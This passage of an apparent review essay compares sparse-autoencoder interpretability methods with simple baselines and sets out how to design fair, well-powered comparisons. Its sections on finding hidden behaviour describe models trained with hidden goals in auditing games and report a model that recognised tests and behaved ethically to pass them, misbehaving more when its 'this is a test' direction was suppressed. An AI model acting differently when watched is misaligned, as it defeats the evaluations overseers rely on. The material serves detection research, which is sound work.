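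Jørgensen and Hansen compared SAEs with prompting on the same concepts. Steering with latents scored nearly as well as prompting on the concept rating alone. This is good evidence that the tags describe what the latents do, and suggests that steering's remaining gap comes mainly from less fluent or less relevant answers. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less suitable for a product than for research.

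They also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to someone who wants a chatbot to mention baseball. It matters more when no instruction will work, such as when the user suspects that the model is hiding something.

### Probes with little or bad data

With plenty of clean examples, an ordinary probe should be hard to beat, because it can use all the information in the activations, some of which an SAE's reconstruction loses. SAEs might help when data are scarce. A probe with thousands of inputs and ten examples can easily fit an accidental pattern, and restricting it to a few meaningful latents leaves fewer such patterns to fit.

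In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks included telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page and whether one statement followed from another. For each SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

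With so many probes, some version of the SAE probe will beat the standard classifiers on some test set by luck. To keep such luck from deciding the result, the team compared two hypothetical practitioners, one who had only the standard classifiers and one who also had SAE probes. Each picked the classifier that did best on validation data and only then looked at its test score. With full data, the second practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average than the first.

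The researchers then made the tasks harder:

- To test scarce data, they used between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- To test unbalanced data, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- To test noisy data, they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- To test a change of data, they altered eight test sets, for example by translating the text.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise. The practitioner sometimes picked them for as many as 40 datasets, so they often scored best on validation data without doing better on test data. They generally did worse than logistic regression on the altered test sets. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the text into French. Its description, "mentions of living rooms",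 omitted the fact that it worked only in English.

Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the size of this advantage depended on the baseline.

| SAE probe | Competitor | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last word or word fragment only | Last word or word fragment only | 2.2% |
| Strongest activation anywhere in the text | Last word or word fragment only | 19.6% |
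| Better of the two | Better of last word and a probe that learns which words to weight | 8.7% |

In the middle row, the SAE probe could use the whole text, while its competitor could use only the end. When both could use the whole text, the SAE probe won less than half as often. The paper mentions 60 datasets, but the percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If those counts are right, the rise and fall comes from a handful of datasets.

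In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a blog post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels write that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the two researchers worked hard on a baseline. They add that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Many papers stop at the first promising result, which is a reason to discount reported gains over a baseline that nobody tried to improve.

*Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection*, from Goodfire, where Cammarata works, is more favourable. It describes probes that find personal information in text, and reports that SAE probes did best when trained on synthetic data and used on real production data. It also reports advantages on noisy labels and non-English text. Goodfire argues that the negative studies mostly used clean data that changed little between training and testing. That criticism does not apply to Kantamneni and colleagues' harder settings,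 though eight altered test sets are few, and a real product's data may differ from the training data in other ways. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, which an independent team could check by having a specialist in ordinary probes work with the same data. Goodfire's claim that probes cost 10 to 500 times less than a language-model judge does not favour SAEs in particular, because an ordinary probe skips the autoencoder and should cost no more than an SAE probe.

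### Google DeepMind's change of course

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, trained probes to recognise harmful requests to a chatbot, a task with a direct safety use. Some requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get round a model's refusals. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks not used in training.

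An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. About 20 latents together fit the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, without limiting it to a few latents. This probe also did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks, so part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded relevant information. They add that "harmful intent" may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the SAE could be working correctly and still fail the task.

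The ordinary probe scored almost perfectly, so the task could show whether SAEs came close to it but not whether they could do better. Smith and colleagues had said in advance that a close result would be encouraging. They treated the result as one of several pieces of evidence, including AxBench and the work by Kantamneni and colleagues, and gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority without calling SAEs useless.

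In an online discussion of the results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that this kind of probing doesn't test what SAEs are claimed to do. Even a perfect SAE, with every concept cleanly separated, might not produce probes that generalise better to new data. The experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, which could be false whatever interpretability method is used. Kantamneni and colleagues concede a similar point about their study. The objection seems right about generalisation, but it doesn't account for the lost information.

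In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the Google DeepMind team drew a general argument from this experience. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations, but later found that it could not tell how a given reconstruction error affected anyone's ability to understand a model. It now recommends that researchers choose a measurable task as a proxy for their real goal, start with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and develop something more complex only if those fail.

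The main risk of this approach is a badly chosen task. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception. Kantamneni and Engels raise another objection against their own results, that many scientific advances took years to become useful. Google DeepMind replies that long projects usually break down into shorter steps, each of which can have its own test. Research aimed only at understanding could also be tested on a prediction, for example that a particular small change to a prompt will stop the model from deceiving its user.

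### Discovering concepts that nobody has named

Steering and probing both start from a concept the researcher already has. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs should be used to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. Google DeepMind similarly calls SAEs a powerful tool for "unsupervised discovery" but recommends building a labelled dataset when the researcher already knows what to study.

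This reply fits the evidence so far, because difference-in-means and probes need labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a concept they haven't thought of. But it only changes the baseline from a probe to anything else that could suggest the same concept, such as a language model prompted to list patterns in the same texts.

Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find flaws in two datasets. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, one of the most informative latents responded mainly to full stops, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. A classifier could therefore do well without learning anything about style. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, they used a latent for bad grammar to find mislabelled sentences. The Google DeepMind team also used SAEs to find flaws in its data,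 such as a difference in how often harmful and harmless requests ended in brackets.

In both of Kantamneni and colleagues' cases, logistic regression could find the same flaw as the SAE. They found the full stops by running the classifier over 2.8 million words and word fragments of other text and seeing that it responded most to punctuation. But they already knew what to look for from the SAE, so this is weak evidence that someone starting from scratch would have noticed. Kantamneni and Engels say that using the SAE was considerably easier in practice, because public tools already describe the latents. They also doubt that logistic regression would reveal a flaw that was only the second or third strongest pattern in the data.

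The grammar latent was also more accurate than the logistic regression baseline on sentences with wrong labels. But all the classifiers had about the same accuracy on the corrected labels overall, so the latent must have done worse on sentences whose labels were right. It may have been less influenced by the bad labels only because it fitted all the labels less closely.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) presents a toolkit for discovery that uses thousands of latents as labels for a text. A researcher can then look for features that differ between two datasets or that tend to occur together. With 16,000 latents, about 800 would differ by chance between two identical sources at the usual 5% significance level, so any difference needs checking on fresh data. Comparison with a partly random autoencoder, like those of Korznikov and colleagues, would show how many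 useful suggestions require learned concepts.

Suppose an SAE suggests 50 differences between two sets of chatbot replies, and 20 hold up on new replies. A language model reads the same original replies and suggests 20 differences, of which 15 hold up. If 12 of those 15 are also among the SAE's confirmed 20, the SAE has found eight differences that the language model missed, and has missed three. Whether this justifies the SAE's cost depends on how important the eight are and how many more the language model would find with the same budget. One participant in the discussion with Marks doubted that SAEs would do better in such a comparison, because they are expensive to train and require access to the model.

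Marks sees another use for SAEs, between discovery and control, when a researcher knows about an unwanted concept but lacks the data to isolate it. In one of his projects, a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies also relied on gender. The team read the descriptions of latents and switched off those related to gender, which reduced this reliance without examples that separated gender from profession. However, deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, but still expects the approach to help with concepts that have no such telltale words. Another participant questioned whether the situation would arise often, since the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting the missing data.

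### Describing activations in words

Some methods give a model's activations to a second language model, which describes them or answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. Because the answers are fluent, it is especially easy to mistake knowledge that came from elsewhere for knowledge in the activations. For example, if the first model has processed "The Eiffel Tower is in", the second may describe the activations as being about Paris, but a person could guess that from the text alone.

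Li and colleagues (2025) therefore use a model that sees only the input text as the baseline. If this baseline answers as well as the model with the activations, the test has not shown that the activations helped. The baseline is most informative when the text doesn't reveal the answer, such as when the question is about a false belief that researchers have trained into the first model. The describing model's general knowledge would then lead it to the wrong answer, and only information from inside the first model could correct it.

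### Finding hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and an investigator who doesn't know what it is tries to find it. This is a good test of the discovery claim because the right answer is known and the investigator can't work backwards from it. In a game that Marks helped to run in 2025, SAEs were useful for uncovering a hidden goal, but semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was also a good baseline. Marks concluded that understanding training data without looking inside a model is easier than he had thought. An outside auditor without access to the training data could not use that baseline, so the best alternative to SAEs depends on what the auditor is allowed to see.

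*AuditBench* (2026) uses a language-model agent as the investigator. The agent examines each model with one set of tools at a time and repeats each investigation 16 times. Some tools read or change the model's activations. Others only let the agent question the model in unusual ways, such as by writing the start of its answer or asking it to play the user. In some versions, a helper model writes and tries many questions at once. These versions make the comparison fairer, because an investigator without access to activations could use the saved effort to ask more questions, and a single plain question would be too weak a baseline.

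Sixteen runs give only a rough result for any one model. If two tools each succeed about half the time, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so only a gap of around 35 points would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Detecting smaller differences requires combining results from many models.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a related measure, which is how much better an agent predicts a model's behaviour with a tool than without it. The paper warns that results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the hidden behaviour into the model, and that nobody knows whether the same tools would help with behaviour that arose naturally. A tool could succeed in an auditing game by detecting traces of that training.

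Google DeepMind describes a case where the behaviour did arise naturally and working with activations helped. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its usual tests showed that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%, revealing misaligned behaviour that ordinary questioning had missed.

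The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, which is in effect difference-in-means with one example on each side. SAEs did not beat it, so the case is better evidence for working on a model's internals than for concept dictionaries. Google DeepMind also notes that side effects are hard to rule out, since disturbing a model's activations could make it misbehave for unrelated reasons. The natural control is to subtract a random direction of the same length. If that also produced misbehaviour in 8% of cases, the tests would provide no evidence of what the model does when it thinks nobody is checking.

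## How should a head-to-head comparison be designed?

Many comparisons of explanation methods are inconclusive because of how they were designed. Some teams recruited too few people to detect the difference they were looking for, and some put more work into one display than the other. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by settling the questions below, in order, before they collect any data.

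### Start with the claim

A researcher who looks through a network's activations for ideas doesn't need a baseline, because an idea is not yet a result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical testing in this field, exempts exploratory work from its recommendations for this reason. The exemption no longer applies once the researcher claims to have found something or built something useful. The examples that suggested the idea can't also confirm it, so the test needs new data.

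| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| This pattern may be worth investigating | None yet |
| The network has learned this concept | The same analysis on networks with random weights |
| This map shows what drove the prediction | Random and model-blind maps, on a test of faithfulness |
| This method helps someone do a task | The strongest cheap alternative, on that task |

### Choose the task and the rival

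The researcher must know the right answers to the task, and the outcome must depend on what participants learned. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. A question about deployment would therefore not have shown who had found the bias, so the main study asked which attributes mattered.

If a study with people is too expensive, Moshkovitz and colleagues accept an automatic score as a substitute, provided researchers have shown that it predicts people's performance on that task. Deletion scores would not have qualified for the husky, leaf and fox tasks, because they did not predict which heat maps helped people.

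A new method should be compared with the best alternative that its intended users could adopt with little effort. Identifying the right established method can take some work. The practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues named 16 attribution methods, and they mostly chose explanation methods because they were easy to implement or well documented (53%) or popular (47%). A reasonable choice is the method that the intended users already have, unless another easy-to-adopt method has outperformed it.

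Researchers can try several rival methods in a pilot and use the best one in the main study, which should have new participants and new test items. If they picked the best rival from the main results, its score would be partly due to luck, and the new method would look worse than it is.

The pilot should also confirm that there is room for improvement. If people already score 95% with the rival, no method can add more than five points. Sixt and colleagues ran more than ten pilots, then a separate study to confirm that the outputs-only display left at least one bias hard to find. A small group in the pilot should get the answer in writing, for example "this network labels most birds behind wire as canaries". If that group does no better, a new display is unlikely to help.

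### Give both methods the same chance

Both methods should explain the same network and, if they use its activations, the same layer. Sarpong and Commey suggest a series of checks for when two attribution methods disagree. The researcher first confirms that both explain the same output and score the same units, such as pixels or patches. The researcher then checks the reference input and how each method removes a feature, and finally the error from any approximation. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement. The same checks make sense before calling one method better.

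Two methods can have the same settings without being equally well tuned. Korznikov and colleagues trained their partly random SAEs with the same settings as the full ones. On one layer of Llama-3-8B, an SAE with fixed random directions explained 43% of the variance with the BatchTopK design and none with the JumpReLU design. The random directions were drawn the same way in both designs, so the JumpReLU failure probably has more to do with the training setup than with random directions. It would be fairer to give each method the same number of tuning attempts on validation data and to report that number. It also helps if the person tuning the baseline wants it to outperform the other method.

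The amount of information is harder to equalise. Sixt and colleagues showed 50 images in every condition, but the outputs-only display had 50 different animals and the counterfactual display had five versions each of ten animals. If the user's time is the main constraint, every group should get the same number of minutes.

### Randomise, blind and preregister

A computer should assign each participant to one display at random. Participants can see which display they have, but they don't need to know which one the researchers invented. Neutral names and equally long tutorials help hide this. The analyst can use coded group names until the analysis is finished.

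Excluding participants after random assignment can undo the randomisation. In two studies by Sixt and colleagues, two annotators decided whom to exclude by reading participants' written answers. They agreed moderately (κ = 0.545 in the first study and 0.643 in the second, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Such answers can also reveal which display a participant saw, for example when someone complains about highlighted regions. It is safer to exclude people only for failing a test that they take before random assignment.

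To preregister a study, researchers publish their hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and statistical tests before they collect data. Readers can then tell a planned test from one the researchers chose after seeing the results. The main result should be the difference between the groups with an interval around it, because a p-value alone doesn't show how large the difference might be.

### How many people does it take?

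For two equally large groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here d is the difference the study should be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of people's scores. z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real.

In the study by Sixt and colleagues, the counterfactual group scored 84.5% and the outputs-only group 80.8%, so d is 3.7 points. Suppose σ is 20 points. This is a plausible value, since each person answered only five yes-or-no questions. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points, and differences in ability would add to it. Then

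n = 2 × 20² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 3.7² ≈ 460

The team analysed groups of 62 and 71 people. On the same assumption, groups that size had only about a 19% chance of detecting a real difference of 3.7 points, but could reliably detect one of about 10 points.

The required group size depends heavily on σ. It would be about 290 people if σ were 16 and about 720 if σ were 25, which is another reason to run a pilot. The team excluded 20% of the people who completed its main study, so analysing 460 per group would mean recruiting about 575. Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one display with the baseline costs around £1,400, or £8.75 per person if each group has 80 people. At that rate, a study with 575 people per group would cost about £10,000.

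Asking each person more questions is often cheaper than recruiting more people. With 20 questions instead of five, the part of σ that comes from luck would fall from 16 points to 8. If the part from ability stayed at 12 points, σ would be about 14.4, and 240 people per group would be enough.

### "No significant difference" does not mean equal

The comparison between counterfactuals and the baseline gave P = 0.441. With a σ of 20 points, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +10.5 points, so counterfactuals could be slightly worse than the baseline or much better.

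To show that two methods are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test. Before the study, they choose a margin m, below which a difference is too small to matter. They then run two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to see whether they can reject the possibility that the new method is worse by m or more, and the possibility that it is better by m or more. If they can reject both, they conclude that the methods are equivalent within the margin. An easier way to run the same test is to check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m.

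With a margin of five points, the result from Sixt and colleagues fails this test because its 90% interval runs from about −2 to +9.4. The sample-size formula also works for equivalence if m replaces d, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 1.28. If the two methods were equal and σ were 20, a study would need about 275 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five points, or about 760 per group to show it within three.

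| 95% interval for the gain over the rival | Conclusion with a five-point margin |
|---|---|
| +6 to +12 | The new method is better by enough to matter |
| +1 to +9 | It is better, but perhaps not by enough to matter |
| −2 to +3 | The two are practically equal |
| −3 to +10.5 | The study can't tell |

The preregistration should also state the equivalence margin, because a critic who chose it afterwards could make it wide enough for almost any two methods to count as equal.

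### Testing a finding against random networks

To test a claim that a network has learned something, researchers should compare that network with networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

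The paper reproduces the problem in BERT, a language model, after replacing its weights with random ones. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. They took the main directions in which each layer's activations varied and tested whether each direction correlated with how positive the review was. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level. With 12 layers and, say, 50 directions in each, about 30 of the 600 tests would be significant by chance.

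The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect that doing so would remove these correlations. But a probe can beat chance without luck, because even a random network receives the same embedding each time a word such as "awful" appears.

The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis on B randomised networks as well as the trained one, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

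If training made no difference, the trained network and the B random networks would be B + 1 similar networks, and the trained one would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is also the smallest possible p-value. With 20 random networks it is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network must beat all of them for the result to be significant at the 5% level. If one random network ties with it, p rises to 0.095.

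Twenty random networks are enough for one test but not for a search through many layers. If researchers test 12 layers and correct for this by dividing the 5% threshold by 12, they need p-values below about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 random networks. They could instead compare the trained network's best layer with each random network's best layer, which requires only one test.

Randomising every weight is only one option. The paper lists several other controls, which statisticians call nulls, and each answers a different question.

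| Null | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Could the input and the architecture produce this result alone? |
| Layers random, word embeddings kept | Was the information already in the embeddings? |
| One block of layers random | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| A random rotation of a layer's activations | Are the individual neurons special, or would any directions do? |
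| A partly trained copy | Did the result appear only late in training? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the probe have fitted any labels this well? |

The null has to suit the method. An ordinary linear probe, for example, does equally well on a rotated network, so the rotated network can't be used to test it. Most of these nulls take little compute because they need no retraining.

The paper applied the test to three probing experiments, using 100 random networks in each.

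| What the probe predicted | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Better, especially in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better, and by much less |
| Latitude and longitude of places, from Pythia-160M | Much better | Better by the final layers, though by less |

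In the experiment on places, the random networks kept the trained word embeddings, which explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates before any layer had processed them. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly. The model had therefore learned some geography, but much of it was in the embeddings rather than in what the layers computed. The researchers similarly warn that a trained layer that does no better than a random one may still contain information about parts of speech, because that information was available in the input.

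The sentiment result is weaker than it looks because it is itself a finding of "no significant difference". Each BERT layer has 768 activations, and the probes learned from only about 900 sentences at a time, so they could easily have fitted chance patterns. The trained network's advantage also grew towards the later layers, some of which might have shown a significant difference with more sentences.

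According to the paper, no such artefacts can remain if the null randomises all the weights. This claim is too strong, because a test at the 5% level still lets through up to 5% of false findings.

A bigger problem is that a perfect attribution method would fail the test. The paper suggests scoring a map by how well it predicts what happens when parts of the input change, and scoring each random network's map against that same random network. A perfect method would explain the random networks perfectly too, so the trained network's map would score no higher than theirs. To find out whether a map depends on what the network learned, researchers should score every map against the trained network, including the maps made from random networks.

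*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a benchmark of practical usefulness can produce false findings if it has no null, though it does not apply its framework to studies of what people understand. Suppose an AI agent finds a model's hidden habit more often with an interpretability tool than without one. The tool's output may have helped, or the agent may have investigated for longer because it had a tool to try. Giving the agent the same tool with output from an unrelated model would distinguish between these explanations.

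### When several explanations fit equally well

An explanation that beats a null may not be the only correct one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny model whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the model still gives the right output, so "the model works through A" fits perfectly, and by symmetry so does "the model works through B". The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simplest one doesn't decide between them.

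In a different experiment, the researcher sets X to 0 but forces A to 1, and the model outputs 1. The explanation that mentions only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that mentions only A, which leaves the one with both units. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits until researchers find those interventions.

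Redundant evidence also affects comparisons of heat maps. Suppose a network can recognise a goldfinch from either its face or its wing alone. Covering one of them leaves the prediction unchanged, so a test that covers one region at a time would score both as unimportant. A map that highlights the face and a map that highlights the wing may disagree completely, even though each shows a region that is enough for the prediction. Testers should therefore cover the regions together as well as separately before they rank the maps.

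### What existing checklists leave out

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a five-point checklist for explainability papers: a clear definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete application, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. None of the five requires a baseline. The requirement for refutable claims comes closest, but an experiment could refute a claim of usefulness by comparing the method with providing no explanation at all. A paper could therefore satisfy all five points with the weakest baseline.

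The ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey published in July 2026 covers attribution methods in more detail. It includes the output being explained, the reference input, the random seeds and whether the map shows signed or absolute scores. It also includes at least one randomisation check and measures of faithfulness and stability. In the checklist, "baseline" means the reference input, and no item requires a rival method. One of the paper's sample reports gives an insertion score of 0.74 for Integrated Gradients without the score of a random ranking, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good.

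Of the three protocols, only the one by Korznikov and colleagues requires baselines, which are their three partly random SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also ask researchers to score these baselines on every metric that supports their claims and to repeat the training several times if they can. The protocol tests whether learning improves the SAE's scores, but not whether the SAE is more useful than a prompt or an ordinary probe.

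| Checklist | Comparison required | Test with people | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | None | Yes, or an automatic test validated on the task | Not included |
| Sarpong and Commey | At least one randomisation check | No | Seeds and variance for sampled methods |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Three partly random SAEs | No | Several training runs where feasible |
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | An explicit null, such as random weights | No | Intervals, or the set of explanations that fit |

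A researcher could follow all four items and still not know whether the new method beats an edge filter. A fifth item would fix this by requiring researchers to name the strongest simple alternative on the stated task and report the difference in performance with an uncertainty interval.

### A design for a new heat-map method

Suppose a team has invented a heat-map method and believes it helps people predict what an image classifier will do. To test this, the team could use the plan below, which would fit on one page of a preregistration.

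| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | The maps help people predict the network's answers better than any of three cheap rivals |
| Network | A classifier of goldfinches and canaries, trained on photographs in which most canaries sit behind wire |
| Automatic check | Make maps from the trained network and from 99 copies with random weights, and score them all on how well they predict which patches matter to the trained network. Continue only if the trained network's maps reach p < 0.05 and also beat an edge filter and a central blob |
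| Pilot | Show 30 people the outputs only, and tell another 30 about the wire in writing. Continue only if the second group scores at least 10 points higher |
| Task | Study 20 photographs with the network's answers, then predict its answers for 40 new photographs without any maps. The network is wrong on half of the new ones |
| Groups | Outputs only; outputs with edge-detected copies; outputs with Grad-CAM maps; outputs with the new maps |
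| Equal conditions | The same study photographs, time limit and tutorial length for everyone, and the same number of design rounds for each display |
| Sample | 150 people per group, assuming a standard deviation of 12 points in the pilot |
| Blinding | Neutral names for the displays, coded groups for the analyst, and comprehension tests before random assignment |
| Analysis | The difference from each rival with a 95% interval, and an equivalence test with a five-point margin. Unanswered questions count as half right |

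The new method has to beat all three rivals, so each test can use the 5% level without a correction for multiple comparisons. If the true gain over each rival were five points, 150 people per group would give the team almost a 90% chance of beating all three. If the method were no better than one of the rivals, the team would have about a 95% chance of showing that the two were equivalent. At £8.75 per person, the main study would cost a little over £5,000.

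If all three intervals lie above zero, the team can say the maps help. It can say they help by at least five points only if all three intervals lie above five, which is likely only if the true gain is about nine points or more. If the new maps turn out to be equivalent to the edge-detected copies, the team should drop the claim of usefulness for this task, even if the maps passed the automatic check.

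Testing with the wire favours heat maps, because a map can highlight the wire but can't single out a property such as the birds' colour. The team should therefore repeat the study with a network that relies on colour before claiming that the method helps people understand image classifiers in general.
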